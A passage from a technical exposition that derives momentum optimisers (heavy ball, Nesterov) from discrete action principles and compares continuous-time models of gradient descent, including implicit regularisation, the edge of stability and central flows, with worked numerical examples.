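m(x(k+1) − 2x(k) + x(k−1))/h² = −∇f(x(k)),

which is Newton's law with a finite difference for the acceleration. Simulations of molecules use the same recursion, the Verlet method. It is also the heavy-ball method with β = 1 and η = h²/m.

The action principle fixes the first and last points, but an optimiser's last point isn't known in advance. The steps can still be computed one at a time, because each equation links only three neighbouring points and can be solved for x(k+1) given x(k−1) and x(k). An optimiser that starts at rest begins with two equal points.

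How closely the steps follow the smooth path depends on the discrete Lagrangian. They follow it exactly if the discrete Lagrangian is the action of the smooth path that joins x(k) to x(k+1) in one tick. Computing this exact discrete Lagrangian usually requires knowing the path already, so in practice one approximates it. Duruisseaux and Leok (2022), in *Time-Adaptive Lagrangian Variational Integrators for Accelerated Optimization on Manifolds*, recall a theorem of Marsden and West that if the approximation's error is of order h^(r+1), where h is the length of a tick, the resulting method has order of accuracy r. A method's accuracy can therefore be judged from its discrete Lagrangian alone, which is a function of two points. Methods built this way are also symplectic, which matters for their long-run behaviour.

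### The heavy-ball method from an action

Friction enters through a weight that grows from step to step, as exp(μt/m) does in continuous time. Take

S = Σ β^(−k) [½|x(k+1) − x(k)|² − ηf(x(k))],

where k runs from 0 to N−1. The derivative of the arriving step with respect to x(k) is

β^(−(k−1))(x(k) − x(k−1)) = β^(−k) · β(x(k) − x(k−1)),

and that of the departing step is

−β^(−k)[x(k+1) − x(k) + η∇f(x(k))].

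Set the sum to zero and divide by β^(−k), which is never zero:

x(k+1) = x(k) − η∇f(x(k)) + β(x(k) − x(k−1)).

This is the heavy-ball method. The derivation contains no Taylor expansion and never assumes that η is small.

For example, let f(x) = x²/2, η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, with the particle at rest at x = 1. The first step is −0.1 × 1 = −0.1, which gives x = 0.9. The second is −0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.18, which gives x = 0.72. The third is −0.072 − 0.162 = −0.234, which gives x = 0.486. The action of these three steps is −0.0702. With the other points fixed, moving 0.9 to either 0.91 or 0.89 raises the action by 0.0001, the square of the shift. The change is the same in both directions, so it has no part proportional to the shift, and the action is stationary at 0.9.

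Every heavy-ball run satisfies the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation, even when the learning rate is so large that the iterates diverge. The action therefore gives the equation of motion but does not guarantee convergence.

The same sum also connects the optimiser with the particle. Apply the rectangle rule, as in the frictionless case, to the Lagrangian exp(μt/m)(½m|x′|² − f(x)). Up to a constant factor the result is the sum above, with

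η = h²/m and β = exp(−hμ/m).

Finite differences gave β = 1 − hμ/m, which agrees with the new formula when hμ/m is small. With m = 1 and h = 0.1, β = 0.9 now corresponds to a friction of μ = 1.05 instead of 1. The new formula is exact on a flat loss, because friction alone multiplies the particle's speed by exp(−hμ/m) in each step.

*Discrete Variational Calculus for Accelerated Optimization* (Campos, Mahillo and Martín de Diego, 2022) uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the weights at the two ends of a tick. This gives the same β and a slightly different η. For a particle with mass 1 and friction 1, a tick of 0.1024 gives β ≈ 0.9 and η ≈ 0.01, a common setting in practice. The paper also splits the loss in each step equally between x(k) and x(k+1). This changes the sum only at its ends, so the equation of motion stays the same.

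The weights need not grow at a constant rate. Campos and colleagues apply the trapezoidal rule to t³(½|x′|² − f(x)), the Lagrangian behind Nesterov's differential equation, and obtain a heavy-ball method with the momentum coefficient

β(k) = (k³ + (k−1)³)/(k³ + (k+1)³).

For large k this approaches (k − 1.5)/(k + 1.5), which is Nesterov's (k − 1)/(k + 2) shifted by half a step. At k = 10 the coefficient is 0.742 and the approximation is 0.739. The action therefore gives nearly the same coefficient as Nesterov's method, but the derived method still takes its gradient at x(k).

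The same discretisation works less well for other members of the accelerated family. The Lagrangian t⁴(½|x′|² − D·t·f(x)), with D a positive constant, gives a theoretical convergence rate of 1/t³, but discretising it produces a method whose learning rate grows with t. Campos and colleagues tested the version with Nesterov's extra force on a quadratic loss with 50 parameters, and it diverged.

### What happens as β tends to zero

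Without momentum (β = 0), the heavy-ball update becomes gradient descent, but the action is undefined. Its weights on successive steps are 1, 1/β, 1/β² and so on, and every weight after the first grows without bound as β approaches 0. For β = 0.1, the weight of the eleventh step is already ten billion.

Rescaling does not help. An overall constant never changes the equation of motion, so one may multiply the sum by β^(N−1), which makes the last weight equal to 1. As β then tends to 0, all the other weights vanish, and the action reduces to

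½|x(N) − x(N−1)|² − ηf(x(N−1)).

Making this action stationary in x(N−1) gives the correct last gradient-descent step, x(N) = x(N−1) − η∇f(x(N−1)), but the action no longer constrains the earlier points.

Choosing a different discrete Lagrangian cannot avoid the problem. The equation at x(k) can determine x(k+1) only if the derivative of ℒ_k with respect to x(k) depends on x(k+1). The derivative of ℒ_k with respect to x(k+1) then depends on x(k), and it appears in the next equation, so x(k+2) depends on both x(k) and x(k+1). Every discrete Euler–Lagrange equation that determines the next point therefore uses the previous two points, whereas gradient descent uses only one. Accordingly, Campos and colleagues require a momentum coefficient that is never zero when they derive an action from a given method.

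Gradient-descent paths can still be among the solutions of an action. One example is the sum of |x(k+1) − x(k) + η∇f(x(k))|², which is zero on every such path and positive on all others. But its equation of motion also has solutions that gradient descent never produces.

### Nesterov's method as a forced heavy ball

Nesterov's method has a two-point memory, so it does not meet this obstacle. To compare it with the heavy ball, follow the points y(k) at which it takes its gradients. Eliminating x from its two lines gives

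y(k+1) = y(k) + β(y(k) − y(k−1)) − η∇f(y(k)) − βη[∇f(y(k)) − ∇f(y(k−1))].

Everything up to the last term is the heavy-ball method. The last term compares the present gradient with the previous one.

Campos and colleagues interpret this term as an external force. Mechanics handles forces that do not come from a potential with the Lagrange–d'Alembert principle: for every small change of the path with fixed ends, the change in the action plus the work done by the force must be zero. In the discrete version, each step carries two forces, F⁻ acting on its first point and F⁺ on its second. The equation of motion becomes

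D₂ℒ_{k−1} + D₁ℒ_k + F⁺_{k−1} + F⁻_k = 0.

West credits this discrete principle to a paper that he wrote in 2000 with Kane, Marsden and Ortiz.

The theorem of Campos and colleagues uses the heavy-ball action without change. For a constant β and η, the forces are

F⁻_k = −β^(1−k)η∇f(y(k)) and F⁺_k = β^(−k)η∇f(y(k)).

The force on the second point of a step thus uses the gradient at the first. Two forces act on the point y(k), one from each neighbouring step, and their sum is

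−β^(1−k)η[∇f(y(k)) − ∇f(y(k−1))].

Adding this to the two derivatives of the action and dividing by β^(−k) gives exactly the four-term formula for Nesterov's method. The theorem also covers momentum coefficients and learning rates that change from step to step. Each such schedule defines a heavy-ball method and a Nesterov method, which differ only in whether the force is present.

On a quadratic loss the effect of the force is easy to see. If f(x) = ½λx², the gradient changes by λ(y(k) − y(k−1)), and the formula simplifies to

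y(k+1) = y(k) + β(1 − ηλ)(y(k) − y(k−1)) − ηλy(k).

The force lowers the momentum coefficient from β to β(1 − ηλ), so it slows the particle most in directions of high curvature. Holanda and Cunha had found this curvature-dependent friction to first order in the time step, and on a quadratic it is exact. In the numerical example, the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Starting from rest at 1, Nesterov's method moves to 0.9, 0.729 and 0.518, a little behind the heavy ball. Both methods overshoot the minimum at zero and are farthest past it at step 9, when the heavy ball is at −0.604 and Nesterov's method is at −0.355. Campos and colleagues also found that Nesterov's method oscillated less than the heavy ball on harder test functions, including one with a curved, flat-bottomed valley in 30 dimensions.

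The theorem is weaker for Nesterov's method than for the heavy ball, because any update rule satisfies a Lagrange–d'Alembert principle if the force can be chosen freely to supply whatever the action lacks. The result is still informative because this force contains only gradients that the method has already computed, and it shrinks in proportion to the time step. The theorem also doesn't rule out another action that needs no force. Such an action exists on the quadratic loss, where the simplified formula is a heavy-ball method with the coefficient β(1 − ηλ). Its action has the weights (β(1 − ηλ))^(−k) as long as ηλ is not 1.

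### High-resolution equations

The force also explains why the heavy ball and Nesterov's method behave differently on strongly convex losses, although both have the limiting equation x″ + 2√σ x′ + ∇f(x) = 0. On a loss with strong convexity constant σ, the usual momentum coefficient is

β = (1 − √(ση))/(1 + √(ση)).

*Understanding the Acceleration Phenomenon via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2018) kept the next terms of the expansion, which are proportional to √η.

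Start with the heavy ball. With the clock t = k√η and the Taylor expansions that led to Nesterov's equation, the update becomes

½(1 + β)ηx″ + (1 − β)√η x′ = −η∇f(x).

For the chosen β, 1 + β equals 2/(1 + √(ση)) and 1 − β equals 2√(ση)/(1 + √(ση)). Multiplying the equation by (1 + √(ση))/η leaves

x″ + 2√σ x′ + (1 + √(ση))∇f(x) = 0.

The only new item is a slightly stronger gradient. For Nesterov's method, add the force. Over one step the gradient changes by about √η∇²f(x)x′, where ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. After the same multiplication, the force contributes √η∇²f(x)x′, up to smaller terms:

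x″ + 2√σ x′ + √η∇²f(x)x′ + (1 + √(ση))∇f(x) = 0.

These are called high-resolution equations, and Shi and colleagues call the extra term the gradient correction. It is a friction that depends on the curvature. Along a direction with curvature λ, the friction is 2√σ for the heavy ball and 2√σ + λ√η for Nesterov's method. If L = 10,000σ and η = 1/L, the friction along the steepest direction is 102√σ for Nesterov's method, about fifty times that of the heavy ball. Nesterov's method gets this curvature information by comparing two gradients, without computing the Hessian.

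Shi and colleagues compared the equations with the methods on the loss 0.005x₁² + x₂², starting from (1, 1). The heavy ball oscillates strongly throughout the run, while the loss under Nesterov's method falls steadily after about 50 steps. Unlike the older equation, the high-resolution equation reproduces this steady fall.

The extra friction does not show up in their convergence rates for the two equations. They prove the same factor exp(−√σ t/4) for both. The advantage appears when time becomes discrete. For Nesterov's equation, the Lyapunov function in the proof decreases faster than the rate requires, by a surplus of

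½√η(|∇f(x)|² + x′ · ∇²f(x)x′),

and the heavy ball has no such surplus. Shi and colleagues use the gradient correction to explain why Nesterov's method can take large steps and still accelerate. For η = 1/(4L) they prove that the gap to the lowest loss is at most

5LR²/(1 + √(σ/L)/12)^k,

where R is the initial distance from the minimiser. This has the best possible dependence on σ/L, but the constant is poor. With L = 10,000σ, the bound falls by a factor of e every 1,200 steps, while Nesterov's own proof needs about 100.

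Maskan, Zygalakis and Yurtsever (2023), in *A Variational Perspective on High-Resolution ODEs*, connect these equations with the action principle in continuous time. It was unclear how to change the Lagrangian so that the Hessian term would come out, so they left the Lagrangian alone and added a force. In the strongly convex case the Lagrangian is exp(2√σ t)(½|x′|² − f(x)), and up to a constant factor the force is

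F = −√η exp(√σ t) d/dt[exp(√σ t)∇f(x)].

The product rule gives F = −√η exp(2√σ t)[√σ∇f(x) + ∇²f(x)x′]. The first term supplies the stronger gradient and the second supplies the Hessian friction, so the result is exactly Nesterov's high-resolution equation. The force of Campos and colleagues tends to the second term alone. The two forces are consistent because the stronger gradient also appears in the heavy ball's equation, so it does not distinguish that method from Nesterov's.

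For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the choice of force is less clear. Maskan and colleagues propose two forces, which multiply the gradient by 1 + √η/t and by 1 + 3√η/t, while the direct expansion of Shi and colleagues multiplies it by 1 + 3√η/(2t). All three equations contain the friction 3/t and the same Hessian term. The equation with 1 + 3√η/t yields Nesterov's method exactly under a semi-implicit Euler scheme, which updates one variable first and then uses its new value to update the other. This is possible even though the equation differs from the direct expansion, because the scheme itself adds errors of order √η.

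This exact match led to a better bound on how fast the gradient shrinks. Shi and colleagues had proved that the smallest squared gradient in the first k steps of Nesterov's method is at most 8568R²/(η²(k+1)³) for η up to 1/(3L). Maskan and colleagues reduced the bound to 12R²/(η²k³) and allowed η up to 1/L. *A Unified Model for High-Resolution ODEs* (Maskan, Zygalakis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate equations for strongly convex losses with one pair of first-order equations containing four constants. Depending on the constants, a single discretisation of that pair gives the heavy ball method, Nesterov's method or one of two newer momentum methods.

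### An energy that cannot rise

Like the particle with friction, the heavy-ball method never gains energy from one step to the next, provided the learning rate is small enough. Write d(k) = x(k) − x(k−1) for the last step and define

E(k) = f(x(k)) + (β/2η)|d(k)|².

The first term is the potential energy, and the second is β times the particle's kinetic energy |d(k)|²/(2η). If the curvature of f is at most L, then E never increases when η is below 2(1 − β)/L.

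The proof takes a few lines. The bound on the curvature means that

f(x(k+1)) ≤ f(x(k)) + ∇f(x(k)) · d(k+1) + ½L|d(k+1)|².

The update rule says that η∇f(x(k)) = βd(k) − d(k+1), so the middle term equals

(β/η) d(k) · d(k+1) − (1/η)|d(k+1)|².

The product d(k) · d(k+1) is at most ½|d(k)|² + ½|d(k+1)|². Insert this, then add (β/2η)|d(k+1)|² to both sides. The left side becomes E(k+1), and the right side contains f(x(k)) + (β/2η)|d(k)|², which is E(k). What remains is

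E(k+1) ≤ E(k) − [(1 − β)/η − L/2] |d(k+1)|².

The bracket is positive exactly when η < 2(1 − β)/L.

In the numerical example, L = 1 and β = 0.9, so the limit is 0.2 and the learning rate of 0.1 is below it. The factor β/2η is 4.5.

| Step k | x(k) | Loss f(x(k)) | Kinetic term | E(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4050 | 0.0450 | 0.4500 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.2592 | 0.1458 | 0.4050 |
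| 3 | 0.486 | 0.1181 | 0.2464 | 0.3645 |
| 5 | −0.029 | 0.0004 | 0.2948 | 0.2952 |
| 9 | −0.604 | 0.1822 | 0.0115 | 0.1937 |

Between steps 5 and 9 the loss rises from almost zero to 0.18 as the particle climbs the far side of the valley, but the energy keeps falling. In this example it falls by exactly a tenth at every step because the numbers happen to satisfy ηλ = 1 − β. In general the energy falls unevenly.

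The condition on η means that η/(1 − β), the heavy ball's effective learning rate on a constant slope, must stay below 2/L. The energy law still holds at β = 0, although the action breaks down there. The kinetic term disappears, and the law reduces to the familiar fact that gradient descent lowers the loss at every step if η < 2/L.

The weight β/2η in the kinetic term is the best choice for this proof. With the full kinetic energy |d(k)|²/(2η), the same argument works only for η up to (1 − β²)/L. For β = 0.9 this is 0.19/L, slightly less than the 0.2/L that the weight β/2η allows. Above 2(1 − β)/L, the energy E can rise. For example, with f(x) = x²/2, β = 0.9 and η = 1, the successive points −1.1 and −0.1 are followed by 0.9, and E rises from 0.455 to 0.855. A rise in energy does not imply divergence, and on quadratic losses the heavy ball remains stable far above this limit.

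The proof does not use convexity, so it applies to non-convex losses, where the rates of the accelerated family do not. If the loss has a lower bound, the energy can fall only by a finite total amount, so the squared steps have a finite sum and the steps tend to zero. The gradient also tends to zero, because η∇f(x(k)) = βd(k) − d(k+1). The proof also needs a bound on the curvature between successive iterates, and a neural network may have no such bound in advance. For the two-weight network with the loss ½(ab − 1)², the curvature along b is a², which is unbounded.

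If the loss is strongly convex, a more elaborate energy also gives a convergence rate. For Nesterov's method, Shi and colleagues use an energy with a potential term, a kinetic term, a mixed term that involves the distance to the minimiser, and a small negative multiple of the squared gradient. They prove their bound on the loss by showing that, for η up to 1/(4L), each step divides this energy by at least 1 + √(ση)/6. The energy cannot be computed during a run because it depends on the unknown minimiser, whereas E(k) requires only the current loss and the length of the last step.

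## How does plain gradient descent get a kinetic energy, and up to what learning rate?

Gradient descent has no action of the kind that yields the heavy-ball method, because each step depends on one earlier point instead of two. Gradient flow, its continuous limit, has a velocity but no acceleration, so it describes a particle without mass. Tanaka and Kunin obtain a kinetic energy by keeping the learning rate η small but nonzero. The steps then follow an equation with an acceleration term, whose coefficient, the mass, is proportional to η. This equation is accurate only while η times the curvature stays well below 1, but training on exact gradients usually drives that product up to about 2 in the direction of highest curvature.

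### A mass of half the learning rate

Suppose that step k happens at time t = kη and that a smooth path x(t) runs through the iterates. One step later the path has reached

x(t+η) = x + ηx′ + ½η²x″ + …

Gradient descent requires (x(t+η) − x(t))/η = −∇f(x(t)). Inserting the expansion and dropping terms of order η² leaves

(η/2)x″ + x′ = −∇f(x).

Tanaka and Kunin call the new term implicit acceleration. It turns gradient descent into a particle with mass η/2 and friction 1.

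Momentum needs one more expansion, x(t−η) = x − ηx′ + ½η²x″, for the previous step. The heavy-ball update then becomes

(η/2)(1 + β)x″ + (1 − β)x′ = −∇f(x),

with mass m = η(1+β)/2 and friction μ = 1 − β. This is the particle with constant friction again, so its Lagrangian is

ℒ(x, x′, t) = exp(2(1−β)t/(η(1+β))) [¼η(1+β)|x′|² − f(x)].

This Lagrangian also belongs to the Bregman family, but that family's convergence theorem isn't useful here. The weight of the loss relative to the kinetic energy does not grow with time, so the theorem's bound never shrinks.

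The exponential factor explains how plain gradient descent can have a Lagrangian in continuous time but no discrete action. In the discrete action of the heavy-ball method, the weight grows by a factor of 1/β at each step, while the continuous factor grows by exp(2(1−β)/(1+β)) over the same time. For β = 0.9 the two are 1.1111 and 1.1110. For β = 0, which is plain gradient descent, the discrete weight would have to grow by an infinite factor at each step, but the expansion gives a finite one, e², or about 7.4.

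The same replacement appears in how long the particle keeps its velocity. When no force acts, the velocity falls by a factor of e in the time m/μ, which is (1+β)/(2(1−β)) steps. For β = 0.9 this is 9.5 steps, and the heavy-ball method, which multiplies its last step by 0.9 each time, takes 9.49. For β = 0 the equation gives half a step, but gradient descent carries nothing over from its previous step. The equation therefore needs a starting velocity that the algorithm does not have, and a poor choice causes an error in the first step or two.

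### Two clocks

The derivation of Nesterov's equation used the clock τ = k√η, whereas this one uses t = kη. In τ, the heavy-ball method has mass ½(1+β) and friction (1−β)/√η, as in the expansion that led to its high-resolution equation. The path is the same on both clocks, but which quantities stay finite as η shrinks depends on the clock and on how β behaves in that limit.

If β stays at 0.9 as the learning rate η falls, inertia becomes negligible compared with friction. On the τ clock, the friction rises from 1 at η = 0.01 to 10 at η = 0.0001, and it keeps growing as η shrinks. On the t clock, the friction stays at 0.1 while the mass falls from 0.0095 to 0.000095 over the same range. If β instead moves towards 1 as η falls, for example as β = 1 − √η, the friction on the τ clock stays at 1 and the mass tends to 1. Nesterov's method keeps its inertia as η tends to 0 because its momentum coefficient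 is tied to the learning rate in this way.

Deep learning usually keeps β fixed. Kovachki and Stuart (2019), in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*, studied this case for losses with bounded first, second and third derivatives. They proved that over any fixed time interval, the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's method with fixed β both stay within a constant times η of the solution of

x′ = −∇f(x)/(1−β).

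This is gradient flow sped up to the particle's terminal velocity, −∇f/μ. They also proved that the second-order equation with mass η(1+β)/2 has an error of the same order in η. Adding a mass therefore does not improve the order of accuracy, because the solution's higher derivatives grow as η shrinks. The mass does, however, give the right behaviour early on. In their runs on two-parameter quadratic losses, the heavy-ball method oscillates before it settles. The second-order equation follows these oscillations closely, while the rescaled gradient flow does not oscillate. The second-order equation follows Nesterov's method less closely at larger learning rates.

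The proof also requires η times the largest curvature to be below (1−β)²/(1+β), which is 0.0053 for β = 0.9. On a quadratic loss, the heavy-ball method stays stable until this product reaches 3.8, so the theorem covers only a small part of the usable range.

To see what happens outside it, Kovachki and Stuart trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They used β = 0.9, batches of 200 images and 500 passes through the data. For comparison they ran gradient descent at the rescaled learning rate η/(1−β). The final training errors were:

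| η | Rescaled gradient descent | Heavy ball | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 10.65 | 10.68 | 10.68 |
| 1/8 | 5.68 | 5.64 | 5.61 |
| 1/2 | 4.39 | 4.02 | 3.72 |
| 1 | no result | 3.68 | 3.28 |

At small learning rates the three methods are practically the same, as the theorem predicts, and momentum helps only at large ones. Kovachki and Stuart conclude that momentum is useful in practice because it follows gradient flow more stably. The quadratic loss supports this, since rescaled gradient descent is stable for curvatures up to 2(1−β)/η and the heavy ball up to 2(1+β)/η, which is 19 times as high for β = 0.9.

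### The same correction without a mass

A finite learning rate can also appear in the potential energy. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) looked for a first-order equation that gradient descent follows more closely than it follows gradient flow. They used backward error analysis, a method from the theory of numerical integration. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) describes the method as adding correction terms to the differential equation until the discrete steps lie on its solution.

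Try x′ = −∇f(x) + ηg(x) with an unknown g. The acceleration along this path is ∇²f∇f to lowest order, where ∇²f is the Hessian, so after a time η the path has moved by

−η∇f + η²g + ½η²∇²f∇f.

This agrees with the gradient-descent step −η∇f if g = −½∇²f∇f. Since ∇²f∇f is half the gradient of |∇f|², the corrected equation is gradient flow on a modified loss:

x′ = −∇[f(x) + (η/4)|∇f(x)|²].

The error of a single step falls from order η² to order η³. Barrett and Dherin call the effect implicit gradient regularisation, because it acts like a penalty on steep regions without being an explicit term in the loss.

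Implicit acceleration gives the same result to first order in η. Write the second-order equation as μx′ = −∇f − mx″. To lowest order x′ is −∇f/μ, and so x″ is ∇²f∇f/μ². Inserting this gives

μx′ = −∇[f(x) + (m/(2μ²))|∇f(x)|²].

For gradient descent, m = η/2 and μ = 1, and the penalty is again η/4. We can therefore attribute the effect of a finite learning rate either to the particle's inertia or to the landscape it moves through, and to this order no measurement of the path can distinguish the two. Giving gradient descent a kinetic energy is thus a choice of description. This description is useful because the standard theorems of mechanics apply to an equation with a Lagrangian, and Tanaka and Kunin use it to study networks with normalisation layers.

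With momentum, the penalty becomes η(1+β)/(4(1−β)²), or 47.5η for β = 0.9. This is 19 times the penalty of 2.5η for gradient descent at the equivalent learning rate, 10η. Kovachki and Stuart prove that momentum methods with fixed β approach a modified gradient flow of this form, with the distance to it multiplied by about β each step. Their printed constant would give 52.5η because their expansion has the wrong sign on x″. Correcting the sign gives 47.5η.

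The two-weight network with the loss f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² illustrates the penalty. Its squared gradient is 2(a² + b²)f, so the modified loss is f · (1 + ½η(a² + b²)). The points with ab = 1 are still minima, but the path now bends towards those with smaller weights, which are also flatter because the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b². Gradient flow from (2, 0) ends where this curvature is 4.47. Gradient descent from the same point ends at 4.42 for η = 0.1 and at 4.14 for η = 0.3. Barrett and Dherin saw the same pattern in this model, and in larger networks they found that higher learning rates led to flatter minima and better test accuracy.

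The penalty does not help gradient descent escape a poor local minimum, because every local minimum of f is also one of the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin's theory holds only up to some learning rate, which they consider too difficult to compute in general. They infer from their experiments that the valid range overlaps substantially with the learning rates used in practice. Later measurements do not support this for training on exact gradients.

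To measure the effect in a real network, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) compares one gradient-descent step with gradient flow over the same time η. Comparing the step with −η∇f would give exactly zero, because the two are identical. Simulating the flow with many small gradient steps would not work either, because each step adds a little of the same error being measured.

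### Testing the equations on a single valley

On the loss f(x) = ½λx², where each gradient-descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, all of these equations have exact solutions. In the time of one step, gradient flow multiplies x by exp(−ηλ), and the flow on the modified loss by exp(−ηλ − ½(ηλ)²). For the second-order equation, trying x = exp(rt) gives ½ηr² + r + λ = 0, and the factor per step is

exp(−1 ± √(1 − 2ηλ)).

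The plus sign gives the slower of its two solutions, which is the one to compare with gradient descent. The other describes how the starting velocity decays.

| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss | Second-order equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 | 0.8998 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 | size 0.368, turning 57° |
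| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 | size 0.368, turning 81° |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.082 | 0.004 | size 0.368, turning 115° |

At ηλ = 0.1 both corrections are far better than gradient flow, and the second-order equation is the best of the three, but at 0.5 it is the worst. Above 0.5 the square root is imaginary, and the particle oscillates around the minimum with an amplitude that falls to 37 per cent of its previous value at each step.

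None of the equations diverges at any learning rate, but gradient descent diverges when ηλ exceeds 2. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, gradient descent jumps back and forth across the minimum. A first-order flow in one dimension cannot reproduce these jumps because it would have to stop at the minimum. The second-order particle can cross the minimum, but friction always removes energy from it, so its swings can only shrink.

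With momentum, the equation remains useful up to larger values of ηλ. For β = 0.9, each step multiplies the size of the swings by 0.94873 in the equation and 0.94868 in the heavy-ball method. At ηλ = 0.1, the swings turn through 18.3° per step in the equation and 18.4° in the method. These angles are 59° and 62° at ηλ = 1, and 102° and 125° at ηλ = 3. Above ηλ = 3.8, the method diverges but the equation does not.

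The heavy-ball method is in fact an exact finite-difference version of the same equation. For any η and β, including β = 0, one can rewrite its update as

m(x(k+1) − 2x(k) + x(k−1))/η² + μ(x(k+1) − x(k−1))/(2η) = −∇f(x(k)),

with the same m = η(1+β)/2 and μ = 1 − β. The friction acts on the average velocity over two steps. If the iterates jump back and forth between two points, x(k+1) equals x(k−1) and that average is zero, so the friction vanishes. A continuous particle cannot avoid its friction in this way. Divergence therefore begins with exactly the motion that the continuous equation cannot represent, a bounce that repeats every two steps.

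### The sharpness rises to 2/η

This failure matters because training does not keep ηλ small, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the exact gradient over all the training examples, and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

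Their basic experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a learning rate η = 2/600, the sharpness kept rising until the network classified 99 per cent of the images correctly, but it never reached 2/η = 600. With η = 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The iterates then bounced along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as on a quadratic loss, and after about 215 steps the loss shot up. On a quadratic loss the run would have diverged, but here the loss came down again and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

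Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. For plain gradient descent, the discrete energy law guarantees a falling loss if the curvature stays below 2/η. In this regime the loss rises on some steps, so the law no longer applies. They saw the same behaviour in eleven small architectures, each trained with two loss functions, and in a language model and standard image networks. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

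Momentum changes the threshold. On a quadratic loss, the heavy-ball method diverges when the curvature exceeds 2(1+β)/η, and Nesterov's method diverges when it exceeds 2(1+β)/((1+2β)η). For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these thresholds are 380 and 136. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness still rose to each method's threshold and levelled off there. Nesterov's method has the lower threshold even though it has more friction in steep directions.

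Staying below the threshold is possible but slow. When Cohen and colleagues accurately integrated the gradient flow of a VGG network, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2227.6. A stable run would need η below 2/2227.6, about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

The sharpness rises less in very wide networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, it drops at the end of training. When each step uses a small random batch, the sharpness does not settle at any predictable value. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why the sharpness rises.

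The mechanical model therefore fails in a few directions and holds in the others. At the edge of stability, ηλ is 0.02 along a direction whose curvature is a hundredth of the sharpness, and the second-order equation is very accurate there. Along the steepest direction ηλ is 2, so gradient descent multiplies the displacement by −1 at each step and the oscillation keeps its amplitude, while the model predicts that the swings shrink to 37 per cent of their size at each step. If the loss were quadratic, the error would stay confined to that direction, but in a neural network the bounces also change the course of the whole run.

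### Central flows

The bounces matter because the curvature of a real loss varies from place to place. Let s(x) be the sharpness at x and u the steepest direction. At a distance y from a point x̄ along u, the gradient is

∇f(x̄ + yu) = ∇f(x̄) + y s(x̄) u + ½y²∇s(x̄) + …

The second term pushes the iterate back across the valley, and it averages to zero as y changes sign. The third has the same sign on both sides, so each bounce moves the parameters towards lower sharpness by ½ηy²|∇s|. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the bounces grow until they push it back below 2/η, and then they shrink. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) credits this explanation of why training does not diverge to earlier work by Damian and two co-authors.

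A small example of the balance is the loss f(y, z) = ½zy² − cz with c > 0, a valley along z whose floor descends at slope c and whose walls have curvature z. Gradient descent multiplies y by 1 − ηz and adds η(c − ½y²) to z. While y is tiny, the sharpness z rises by about ηc per step. Once z passes 2/η, |y| grows, and z starts to fall when y² exceeds 2c. If z then stays near 2/η for a long time, the changes in z must nearly cancel, so the average of y² is about 2c.

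Cohen and Damian's group use the same argument for any loss. They average the gradient over the bounces and write σ² for the mean of y². On the clock t = kη, the averaged path obeys

x′ = −[∇f(x) + ½σ²∇s(x)].

The sharpness stays at 2/η only if σ² = −2∇s · ∇f/|∇s|². With this value, the equation becomes gradient flow with the component along ∇s removed, which is called the central flow. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. When several eigenvalues reach the threshold together, a matrix replaces σ².

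The loss on the central flow never rises. The iterates sit on the walls of the valley, and when one direction bounces, their average loss is σ²/η higher than the flow's. This explains how a run can make steady progress while its measured loss jumps up and down. A larger learning rate η speeds up the motion but also shrinks the region that the flow can enter.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow by running it alongside gradient descent on six small networks, including convolutional, transformer and recurrent networks, trained on 1,000 images or short number-sorting tasks. In one run with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached 200 around step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout the run, while its distance from gradient flow grew. The predicted σ² also matched the measured size of the bounces.

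The same paper tests the η/4 penalty. Below the threshold, the modified flow tracked gradient descent more closely than plain gradient flow did, though plain gradient flow was already close. At the edge of stability, both flows failed to track gradient descent, and most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arose there. Cohen and colleagues also warn against testing the theory by adding a gradient penalty to the loss, as Barrett and Dherin did in part of their work, because such a penalty lowers the stability threshold. In one run with η = 0.01, a penalty of 0.01|∇f|² made the sharpness level off at 78 instead of 200, so a better test result may come from the lower sharpness and be weak evidence about the implicit penalty.

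The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. At very high learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of a run, which the flow never does. The flow is also less accurate with the cross-entropy loss and with activation functions that have kinks. The 2024 version does not cover momentum or mini-batches.

### Following the bounces themselves

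*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a regime, governed by a small parameter, in which the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. The flow can therefore be derived by systematic expansion, rather than by fixing σ² from the observed behaviour of the sharpness, as in the original argument.

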